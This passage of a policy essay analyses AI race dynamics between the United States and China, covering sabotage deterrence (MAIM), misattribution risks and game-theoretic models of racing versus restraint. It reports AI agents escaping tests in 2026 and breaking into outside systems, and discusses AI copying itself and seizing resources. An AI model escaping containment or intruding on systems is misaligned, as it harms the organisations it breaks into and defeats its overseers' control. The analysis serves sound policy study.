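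Suppose a government official begins by thinking it equally likely that haste greatly increases the risk of rogue agents and that it hardly matters. She thinks a year like 2026 was 90% likely if haste matters a lot, and 60% likely if it hardly matters, because persistent and capable agents would sometimes escape from unhurried companies too. The events of 2026 should then raise her confidence that haste matters a lot from 50% to 60%. They should make her far more confident that agents can get out and do real damage, since that has now happened at several companies.

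Better records would let investigators compare hurried and unhurried projects inside the same company, where the staff, models and monitoring are much more alike than between competitors. For each escape, the company could report how long it had planned to spend on safety checks, how long it actually spent, and whether a deadline had moved. It would also need to report the number of agent runs.

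## Judging how rivals will react

Better records would help a government see how haste affects its own AI agents, but it also has to judge how rivals will react to that haste. A rival that expects to catch up within a year will probably spend more money and wait, but one that expects to fall behind permanently may do something drastic while it still can.

### From racing to conflict

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller explains that an AI race leads to fighting only if it gives national leaders a new reason to use force and they then decide that force is worth the risk. Discussions of the danger often consider only the first condition.

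Analysts can use satellite images to count missile silos and measure a data centre, but not to see what the model inside the data centre can do. Much of the progress is in data, code and training methods that outsiders never see. Officials who assess a rival's AI therefore have to consider a wide range of possibilities, and cautious planners prepare for the worst.

The worst possibility is an irreversible loss. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), the US is trying to gain a decisive advantage in AI first, on the reasoning that if China did so, America's economic and military dominance would disappear, and some fear that Western liberal democracy would too. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, raised a similar concern in September 2026, warning that countries ahead in AI could invoke national security to restrict technology and monopolise industry standards, according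 to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

When each side worries about falling behind, both speed up, as in any security dilemma. If one country doubles its spending on data centres because it fears coming second, the other may do the same, and the first will take this as proof that it was right to worry.

Faster AI also leaves less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker nuclear power that is losing ground might hand launch decisions to machines, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They also describe how a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival's secret cyberattacks had already compromised its networks, so both sides could expect to win.

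The trailing country may try to slow the leader by force. The methods Mueller lists include hacking, sabotage, assassination and missile strikes, and the targets include laboratories, chip factories, power supplies and researchers. The leader might also attack to stop others from catching up, and Mueller cites a RAND working paper on this possibility, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

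War could also start over Taiwan, which China claims and whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. American AI companies depend on those factories, while export controls already stop China from buying many of the best chips. A blockade would probably slow American AI more than Chinese AI, which could tempt Beijing if it thought it was about to lose the AI race permanently. The same dependence would make Washington more willing to fight. Chinese leaders would still have to accept the enormous losses that any war over Taiwan would bring, so the AI race mainly adds to a danger that already exists.

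Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Open war over AI alone therefore looks unlikely unless one side is clearly gaining a large lead, though quieter attacks could start much earlier.

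### Acting on beliefs

A government decides whether to attack based on its beliefs about its rival, which can be wrong. Suppose the trailing country counts permanent domination by the leader as a loss of 100, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the leader is about to achieve it. Sabotage would halve that chance but bring retaliation, which the country counts as a loss of 10. Because sabotage would reduce the expected loss from domination by only 2.5, the country holds back. If its intelligence service raises the estimate to 30%, the reduction becomes 15 and the country attacks, even though the leader's AI may be the same in both cases.

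The break-even point in this example is 20%. If the attacker can hide, so that there is only a one in five chance that anyone traces the sabotage, the expected retaliation drops from 10 to 2, and the country attacks whenever its estimate is above 4%. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to conceal may achieve less. If the hidden attack removes only a tenth of the danger, the break-even point returns to 20%.

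He describes three ways to discourage such an attack, and each would work in the example with the 30% estimate. The leader could protect its projects well enough that sabotage removes only a quarter of the danger. Sabotage would then reduce the trailing country's expected loss by 7.5, less than the 10 it loses by attacking. The leader could also threaten retaliation that would inflict a loss of 16. Or it could reassure the trailing country that losing would be bearable, so that defeat counts as a loss of 60 instead of 100 and sabotage reduces the expected loss by only 9.

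Protection is expensive, slows researchers down and may be useless if one weak point remains. Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible. Reassurance has to overcome years of suspicion, and Mueller expects rivals to believe actions over words. He thinks that racing hard may make reassurance more difficult, but that holding back won't necessarily change a rival's mind much.

Companies can unintentionally raise a rival's estimate of their progress. An executive who tells investors that superintelligence is a year away is also telling foreign intelligence services. An exaggerated claim may bring the company investment while exposing its country to the risk of sabotage.

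### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats the threat of sabotage as a possible source of stability. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without suffering a devastating reply. They claim that if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, because they would be at the winner's mercy if the bid succeeded and in danger if the state lost control of the AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the great powers are already in this situation, whether or not they have agreed to it.

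The methods form an escalation ladder:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling systems or power stations that keep a data centre running.
4. Armed forces attack the data centres themselves, which the paper considers probably unnecessary.
5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, or widens the conflict.

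A front-runner that expects rivals to disable its project has less to gain from racing to superintelligence and more reason to accept limits. But rivals have to discover the project in time and disable it for long enough to matter. Both sides also have to agree roughly on which projects invite attack, and keep an attack on a data centre from growing into a general war. The paper therefore recommends better cyberweapons for disabling AI projects, data centres far from cities, and clear communication about the escalation ladder. Mueller cites it for the possibility that the United States could deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure its rivals.

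### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a state could see a rival's project clearly enough, or disable it reliably enough, for MAIM to work as nuclear deterrence does. AI systems might take over most of a company's research without outsiders noticing, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. The security measures that protect a leading project's model weights from theft also keep out the foreign spies on whom MAIM depends.

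Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that a frontier project is hard to hide because it needs huge data centres and many employees, and its security is far from perfect. This is a good answer to the worry that a state might miss a project altogether, but it is weaker on timing, because a saboteur also has to know what the newest model can do. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing in the summer of 2026, so a foreign intelligence service could easily learn too late what a rival's model can do.

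Sabotage also might not delay a project for long enough. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 totaled 25 days. If each act of sabotage caused a similar delay, a rival would have to succeed about seven times to erase a six-month lead, and the company would tighten its security after each one. Other American companies would keep working in the meantime. Destroying the chips would cause a much longer delay, but it would mean openly attacking a nuclear power.

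Mueller raises a different problem, citing *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a commentary on MAIM that he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr. If the trailing state and the leader sabotage each other's programmes, the trailing state may welcome the exchange because the leader loses more. This supports the prediction that rivals will attack. But it also means that the leader can't easily deter them by threatening to retaliate in kind, so they may attack even a leader that isn't trying to dominate anyone. Nuclear deterrence lacks this weakness because losing cities is a disaster for either side, whoever is ahead.

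In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that MAIM does not yet meet the conditions for deterrence and needs changes, including earlier and clearer limits that would provoke sabotage if crossed. If AI started to improve itself quickly, rivals might have too little time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines have never needed to be exact, and that vague ones worked in the Cold War. Mueller agrees that a precise line can let an opponent safely move right up to it, while a vague one may keep the opponent further away. But vagueness deters only if both sides can tell which actions bring them closer to the line. The same training run might produce a better programming assistant or the start of self-improving research, so a developer could cross the line without knowing it.

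The remaining condition is that attacks don't lead to a wider war. Rendall and colleagues cite Burdette and Demelash, as well as Wildeford and Delaney, who all doubt that a nuclear power would go to war to stop a rival's AI research. If they are right, threats of the most severe attacks aren't believable, and the mildest attacks may cause only short delays. MAIM is more convincing as a forecast that rivals will spy on and sabotage one another than as a way to keep the peace.

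### Would moving faster be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in her chapter of the collection that if uncertainty leads to conflict, ending the uncertainty sooner might prevent it. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when everyone knows that something powerful may be coming but nobody knows how far along the others are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's limits and stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

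She also expects AGI to help once it arrives. A government considering a blockade could have the system simulate how the other side would interpret it, how it would affect trade and where it might lead to fighting. Rival governments would each build their own simulator but agree on how to test the simulators and present the results. Even rough agreement about a move's consequences would make misunderstandings less likely.

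Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he reports that by 2025 outside testers often got only days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed releasing one for many months. He concedes that some of the change came from better testing methods, but companies also released models with known faults. At that time, the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax safeguards if others did.

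He warns of four kinds of crisis. Terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon, people could lose control of a frontier system, or a state could attack to stop a rival from getting ahead. In the fourth, a "flash war", automated military systems respond to each other so fast that they cause serious damage before people understand what is happening. The name comes from the stock market's flash crash of 2010. The Cold War powers had years to set up hotlines and develop shared habits of restraint, but he thinks AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

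Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. She puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while he expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If she is right, even doubling the pace would leave 7 to 15 years of the ambiguity she fears. The dangerous period is already short on Brundage's timeline, so more speed would remove little of it.

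Whether a shorter period is safer also depends on how speed affects the monthly risk. Suppose the ambiguous period lasts 60 months and each month carries a 0.5% risk of a serious crisis. The risk of at least one crisis over the whole period is about 26%. If developers finish in 30 months but rushing doubles the monthly risk to 1%, the total is still about 26%. If they keep the original pace and greater openness halves the monthly risk to 0.25%, the total falls to about 14%.

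Kreps's argument also depends mostly on openness. She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results, computing power and energy use. She admits that a state that opens up may lose out to one that doesn't, and that shared forecasts could mislead everyone if leaders trusted them too much. Racing tends to make developers more secretive, so the speed she recommends may undermine the openness her argument requires. She makes a good case for letting rivals see more of one another's progress, but gives little reason to hurry.

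### When a rogue agent looks like a foreign attack

Rivals may also react to an incident that no government caused. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and, looking for computing power, breaks into a firm that supplies the Chinese navy. Chinese investigators find stolen passwords, unfamiliar malware and traffic that began in an American data centre and passed through several countries. An American intelligence operation would leave much the same traces. The agent's odd behaviour might not rule out espionage, since spies often break into a harmless-looking company to reach another target.

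The investigators would have expected something like it. Chen's September article named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new threats to cybersecurity, according to Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told The New York Times, Digi24's source, that the warning showed China regards foreign models as an active threat. *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026) reported that two months earlier, the Chinese industry ministry had announced security risks in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

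An American denial would help very little. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 90% chance that the US government was behind the break-in and a 10% chance that a rogue agent was. They expect Washington to deny involvement every time it is innocent and 80% of the time when it is guilty. A denial should then lower their estimate that the government was responsible only from 90% to 88%.

It would help much more if the company told the Chinese authorities about the escape before they noticed anything. If the authorities expect such a warning in half of all genuine escapes but only 5% of government operations, the probability that the government did it falls to about 47%. But the company has to know about the escape first, and Anthropic's earliest break-ins stayed undisclosed for about three months.

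A government that really did attack could also blame a rogue agent, and the more often agents escape, the more believable this excuse becomes. Mueller considers secret attacks hard to deter because a state that expects to stay hidden doesn't fear retaliation.

Governments can correctly identify an AI agent as the source of an intrusion. Australia named an OpenAI agent as the intruder in its health data portal, and the case didn't lead to a confrontation with the United States, but the two countries are allies. The danger is greater between rivals in a crisis, when a break-in at a military supplier could look like preparation for an attack and there may be only hours to investigate. It increases further if either side has allowed its systems to strike back automatically, because a single escaped agent could then start the kind of flash war Brundage describes.

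### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign in China's public statements or actions that it is racing for superintelligence, and nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in the policies that follow from this story.

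China's industrial policy mostly fits this view. According to Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), the AI Plus plan covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Most of the plan is about getting AI into factories, hospitals, phones and city offices, though the science part includes automated research. Chinese companies also give away some of their strongest models. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Gu (2026) celebrated Kimi K3 as a model anyone could download. A government that hoped to win with a secret decisive system would be unlikely to celebrate that.

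Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies can't yet lead. Yao Shunyu, a senior AI researcher at Tencent, said in January 2026 that China's main bottlenecks were software and the capacity to make chips, above all the machines that print circuits on them. He added that Chinese researchers prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026)). This matches what Mueller calls a "fast follower" strategy, in which China lets the Americans get to AGI first, learns from them and tries to make better use of the results. If China follows because it lacks chips, it might behave differently once it has them.

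Chen's article supports the idea that China is competing hard. He calls AI a new arena for rivalry among major powers, and wants China to mobilise resources nationwide, become self-reliant and concentrate on applications, with security as a basic requirement. According to Dima, he argued that the American military's use of AI in the war between Israel and Iran had fundamentally changed how countries fight, and that whoever uses algorithms to find targets more precisely can gain the initiative. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported his call for a comprehensive system to prevent and control the risks. He stresses the dangers of foreign propaganda, espionage, cyberattacks and threats to the party's rule. None of this amounts to a plan for superintelligence, but a security minister would be very unlikely to publish such a plan if it were secret.

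Chinese officials know about the risk of losing control of AI. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes a 2025 safety framework in which the country's cyberspace regulator warned that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humanity for control. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. Yet Mint found that the people who build and regulate China's leading models don't intend to slow down while they are behind. Some engineers consider an existential threat remote.

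On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further and warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for a slowdown, and it may express only the journal's view.

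Chinese companies are also talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they could build systems that improve themselves before thinking much about where that leads.

An American slowdown wouldn't necessarily reassure Beijing. Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) reports that the Global Times described Amodei's September essay as a Cold War manual for holding China back. The newspaper pointed out that he also wanted tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. State media would probably have been suspicious of any American proposal, but these demands made the suspicion easy to justify. A front-runner that slows down while tightening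 restrictions on its rival may reduce the danger from its own agents without making the rival feel safer.

The evidence fits a China that is trying to catch up, spread AI through its economy and keep it under the party's control much better than one that is racing to build superintelligence. China probably wouldn't stop just because the United States did, but a follower slows somewhat when the leader does, while a determined racer with enough chips would not. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could itself push China into one. The US government could watch for signs that China has started racing, such as leading companies no longer publishing their best models, computing power moving into one state-run project, and AI researchers disappearing from public view.

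## Weighing the estimates in a worked model

Once a government has estimated what a lead is worth, how dangerous haste is and how its rival will react, it has to combine those estimates into a decision. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) combines them in a RAND model of two countries that needs only four inputs. The model leaves out a great deal, but anyone can work through it by hand and see which factual disagreements lead to different policies.

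### Four inputs and a threshold

Each country chooses to be careful or to race, without knowing what the other will choose, and exactly one of them builds AGI first. The inputs are:

- A, the value of AGI to the country that builds it first.
- B, its value to the other country, which can still adopt it later.
- x, the chance that a careful country comes first against a racing one. It is below one half. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance.
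- c, the cost of the extra danger from racing, such as loss of control, misuse or war. Both countries bear all of it if either one races.

A country's expected payoff depends on both choices:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Race | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Against a careful rival, racing raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. Coming first instead of second is worth A − B, so racing pays when

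(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Abraham and colleagues use only letters. As an illustration, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that builds it and 40 to the other, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating a racing one. The threshold is then 0.2 × 60 = 12, and the payoffs on either side of it look like this:

| | c = 8 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 70 | 70 |
| Careful while the rival races | 50 | 38 |
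| Race while the rival is careful | 74 | 62 |
| Both race | 62 | 50 |

At c = 8 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a country 74 instead of 70 if its rival is careful, and 62 instead of 50 if its rival races, so each country races regardless of what it expects the other to do. Both end up with 62, but each would get 70 if both were careful.

At c = 20, the two rivals are in a coordination game. If one is careful, the other now earns 70 by being careful too and 62 by racing, so neither wants to change when both are careful. But if one races, the other still earns more by racing (50) than by being careful (38), so a race is stable too.

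Each country then has to judge how likely its rival is to be careful. A careful country gains 8 if its rival is also careful and loses 12 if its rival races, so caution is the better choice only if the chance of a careful rival is above 60%. In general, that chance has to be above 12/c, so at c = 60 it only has to be above 20%.

### How soon AGI might arrive

Countries can change their pace. In the repeated version of the model, both choose again each round until AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues consider a grim trigger, in which both countries are careful until one races, and from then on both race.

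Let q be the chance that AGI arrives in any given round, and suppose for now that both countries earn the same from ordinary AI at either pace. At c = 8, a country that keeps to the arrangement can expect 70. If it breaks the arrangement, there is a chance q that AGI arrives before the rival responds, which gives the country 74. Otherwise both race, and it gets 62. Its expected payoff is

74q + 62(1 − q) = 62 + 12q,

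which exceeds 70 only if q is above two-thirds. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the round, breaking the arrangement earns 63.2. At 80% it earns 71.6. So a cost of 8, which makes both countries race in a single decision, can support restraint as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive before the rival can respond.

A round in this model is the time a rival needs to notice and react. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month, racing in secret is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for almost two years. If the chance is 20% a month, about five months is enough. Each side therefore has the least reason to hold back when AGI looks close and both are slow to see what the other is doing.

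The countries' earnings before AGI also matter. Suppose each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. At c = 8, a lone racer gains 4 when AGI comes. If a cautious country earns 1 more per round than a racer before then, perhaps because it avoids accidents, restraint is stable whenever the expected wait is over four rounds, which means q is below 20%.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, but this depends on cautious developers earning more than racers in the meantime. If racers instead earn 1 more per round, because faster developers sell better products, a distant AGI can make racing more attractive. Restraint is then never stable at c = 8. At c = 20, it is stable only if q is above 11%, because over a longer wait the racer's extra earnings would outweigh the danger at the end.

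In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the trailing firm always races, while the leader goes as far beyond safety research as it thinks worthwhile, then stops until safety research or its rival catches up. A leader can therefore have a selfish reason to wait even if its rival keeps going, a kind of restraint that a choice between two speeds doesn't capture. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

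### Does a second racer add to the danger?

In the RAND model, one racing country is enough to bring the full shared harm, c, so caution makes no one safer once a rival is racing. A country facing a racing rival gets 58 − c if it is careful and 70 − c if it races, so racing is better by 12 whether c is 8, 20 or 2,000. At c = 100, both countries race and each expects to lose 30, because holding back alone would mean losing 42.

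*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the "cancellation effect" and centres its argument on it. The paper objects that the RAND model describes countries deciding whether to start a race. Its own analysis starts with a race already under way and takes the rival's speed as given. Because both sides suffer the same catastrophe, its size doesn't affect the decision to race, and a bigger catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which they race at an expected loss. The paper also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow anyone down. The events of 2026 only partly fit that prediction, because OpenAI briefly paused training after its agents escaped.

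The paper proposes two remedies, which can be tried in the RAND example at c = 8. If the winner shares some of its gains, so that coming first is worth 85 and coming second 55, the threshold falls to 6 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. If a racing country faces a penalty of its own, a penalty above 4 stops it from racing against a careful rival, and one above 12 stops it from racing at all. A court could impose such a penalty on a company, but it would be hard to impose one on the United States or China.

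The cancellation depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations but don't work out the alternative, so the following extension is not theirs. Suppose each country loses a further d when both race. Each then gets 70 − c − d, while a country that is careful against a racer still gets 58 − c, so caution is the better reply to racing when d is above 12.

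| | d below 12 | d above 12 |
|---|---|---|
| c below 12 | Both race | One races and the other holds back |
| c above 12 | Both race or both are careful | Both are careful |

For example, at c = 8 and d = 15, a lone racer gets 74, its careful rival gets 50, and if both race they get 47 each. Each country wants to race, but only if the other doesn't. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, because in their model it arises only if caution improves a country's chance of coming first. If a second racer adds enough danger, chicken can arise without that odd condition. At c = 20 and d = 15, each country gets 35 if both race, while a careful country facing a racer gets 38, so caution is best whatever the rival does.

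The size of d depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes only from the flaws in the first AGI, a second racer may add little, since one hurried winner replaces another. If it comes from agents that escape during development, as they did in 2026, each racer adds its own accidents. Two racers that each have an independent 10% chance of a disaster have a 19% chance of at least one, so the second adds almost as much danger as the first. On that assumption, c = 20 implies d = 18, and caution is the better choice. A second racer can also frighten the first into taking fewer precautions, as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

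The RAND assumption makes sense for a final sprint to a single decisive system, but it describes the years before that sprint poorly.

### A moratorium against a 15% risk

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint, compares racing to superintelligence with a moratorium. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it wins, there is no catastrophe. A racing state wins more often, but its superintelligence causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. When W = 1, a safe loss is worth nothing, and when C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

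Take two equally capable states with W = 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning rises to about 82% when luck plays little part. Its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C),

which falls below 0.5 once C is above about 1.6. Above that level a state pauses if its rival does. To pause while its rival races, it needs a much higher C:

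| Conditions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Winner takes all, more luck (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Smaller prize, little luck (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.81 | 5.91 |

In the preprint's equations, σ measures how much luck determines which state wins, and a higher σ lowers both thresholds. The preprint describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in its equations.

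When the states are not equal, the leader may pause while the follower races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and the first row's conditions apply. At C = 2 the leader pauses, because it would still have a 62% chance of winning if the follower raced. The follower races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The preprint calls this outcome "Subversion". The leader might reasonably pause anyway, but it should not expect the follower to do the same.

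In this model, unlike the RAND model, a state has some reason to hold back against a racer, because only the winner's precautions matter and a careful state that comes first prevents the catastrophe. If the RAND example is changed in the same way, so that c arises only if a racing country wins, two higher thresholds replace the threshold of 12. A lone racer comes first 70% of the time and gets 82 − 0.7c, so mutual caution is stable once c is above about 17. Against a racer, a cautious country gets 58 − 0.7c and a racing one gets 70 − c, so caution is better once c is above 40. The prospect of a very large catastrophe can therefore deter a country from racing even when its rival is already doing so.

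The 15% estimate is less well supported than the algebra. It comes from surveys of AI researchers, including one of over 2,700, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. Such surveys don't measure how much danger racing adds to a careful project. The model also assigns no risk to a state that pauses, and it assumes that a moratorium still ends with someone safely building superintelligence, which a real moratorium could not guarantee.

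Another problem is that one number sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it. In the first row, raising the risk from 15% to 30% makes a state less willing to hold back alone, when it ought to make it more willing. The threshold rises from 8.9 to about 21 because the riskier racer also becomes much faster. If its speed stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 3.1.

According to the preprint, governments increasingly fear losing control, which would raise C and make a moratorium more likely. Part of its evidence is an October 2023 American executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. Both points are reasons to be cautious about the forecast, though they don't affect the equations.

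### From a dilemma to a problem of trust

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs as a supporter of racing would see them and change one number at a time:

| | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
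| After adding cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the model's numbers matters, not their size. The model lowers the payoff for a mutual race because it assumes several largely independent routes to catastrophe, including misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to AI. Making AGI follow its developers' goals would remove only the danger of a takeover by misaligned AGI.

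This first change makes a race look worse but doesn't alter either government's best choice. Each still does better by racing, whether its rival races or holds back. Warning a government about the dangers of a race is therefore not enough to stop it from racing if it believes its rival will race regardless.

The next change, to the payoff for racing alone, matters more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it to 3, arguing that a state may need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals and that theft or sabotage could stop it from getting there. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing now does as well as restraint against a careful rival and better against a racing one, so any doubt that the rival will be careful makes racing the better choice.

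Their case therefore depends on the last change, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Some of that increase comes from joint safety work and enforceable rules, which the states would first have to agree on. If they could agree, each would prefer restraint as long as it trusted the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself.

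*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar result by accepting the strongest case for racing. Katzke and Futerman assume that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. A rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it finished. Losing control of an AI that could defeat any army would also be especially dangerous, and the rapid progress needed to gain that advantage would leave little time to learn how to control the AI. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which could end its democracy.

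They call this a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint but each would race if the other did. Their example gives each state 10 if both cooperate, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (The printed table matches their explanation only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) Taken literally, these payoffs make holding back worthwhile if there is at least an 11% chance that the rival will too, compared with 60% in the RAND example at c = 20. Both examples describe the same kind of game, but the trust dilemma example makes trust look much easier because it assumes such a large gain from cooperation.

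Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It goes ahead if it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, but holds back if it considers losing control more than about twice as bad. The decision depends just as much on the 20% estimate. If China depends on American progress, an American pause might lower that estimate, and at 5% the United States would hold back even if it considered the two outcomes equally bad.

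### Which estimates matter most

Much of the disagreement is about the value of coming first and how much speed helps a country get there. Both affect the threshold without any change in the danger:

| Belief about the race | A | B | x | Threshold for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner dominates and speed nearly decides who wins | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 40 |
| The worked example | 100 | 40 | 0.3 | 12 |
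| The other country soon adopts most of the benefits | 100 | 80 | 0.3 | 4 |
| It also copies so well that racing hardly helps | 100 | 80 | 0.45 | 1 |

Aschenbrenner's expectations are close to the first row. Historical work by Horowitz and Ding, which stresses adoption over invention, fits the third, and widespread distillation would move the race towards the fourth. At c = 8 or c = 20, someone who believes the first row should see a prisoner's dilemma and someone who believes either of the last two should see a coordination game, so they could recommend different policies even if they agreed completely about rogue agents.

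The value of c is the probability of catastrophe that racing adds, multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause. If that loss were 1,000 on the same scale, c = 8 would mean that racing adds 0.8 percentage points to the probability, and c = 20 would mean that it adds two. Nobody can measure the danger that finely. If the loss were only 100, racing would have to add 12 points to reach the threshold, so people who agree about the probability can still disagree about the policy if they differ on how bad a catastrophe would be.

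A small change in one estimate can reverse a close result, as with the official who raised her confidence that haste matters from 50% to 60% after the incidents of 2026. Suppose she thinks racing adds 2 percentage points of risk if haste matters a lot and 0.2 points if it hardly matters. With a loss of 1,000, her estimate of c rises from 11 to 12.8 and crosses the threshold. She would be wrong to treat that as a firm case for caution, since a slightly larger first-mover advantage would reverse the result.

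Someone who thinks misalignment is easy to fix should still include in c the risk of war over Taiwan, which Rendall and colleagues expect a race to increase.

The inputs may also rise together, although the RAND model treats them as independent. If the value of coming first doubles from 100 to 200, the threshold rises from 12 to 32, and a country that estimated c at 20 should now race. But an AI powerful enough to double the prize might also double the harm if people lost control of it. That would raise c to 40, and mutual caution would be stable again. This is the most useful part of Katzke and Futerman's argument, because anyone who cites the enormous power of AGI as a reason to race also has to count the harm that power could cause.

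### When the states disagree about the risk

Both the RAND model and the moratorium model assume that the two states see the danger in the same way. Suppose instead that the American government estimates c at 20, the Chinese government estimates it at 8, and each knows the other's view. China races whatever the United States does. The United States would prefer mutual caution, but with China racing, it gets 50 from racing and 38 from caution, so it races too. The result is the same if the American estimate is the lower one, so in the basic RAND model the less worried government decides the outcome for both.

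Both governments would gain from an enforceable agreement, even if they disagree about the danger. By their own estimates, the less worried government would get 70 instead of 62, and the more worried one 70 instead of 50. But the less worried government would still be tempted to break the agreement, so the other would need a way to check that it was complying.

If the more worried government also believes that a second racer adds a loss of 15, it holds back while its rival races, because it expects 38 from holding back and 35 from racing. The rival expects 74. The worried government has a reason to hide its fears, since appearing unworried might persuade the rival to hold back instead. Public dismissals of the danger are therefore poor evidence of what a government believes.

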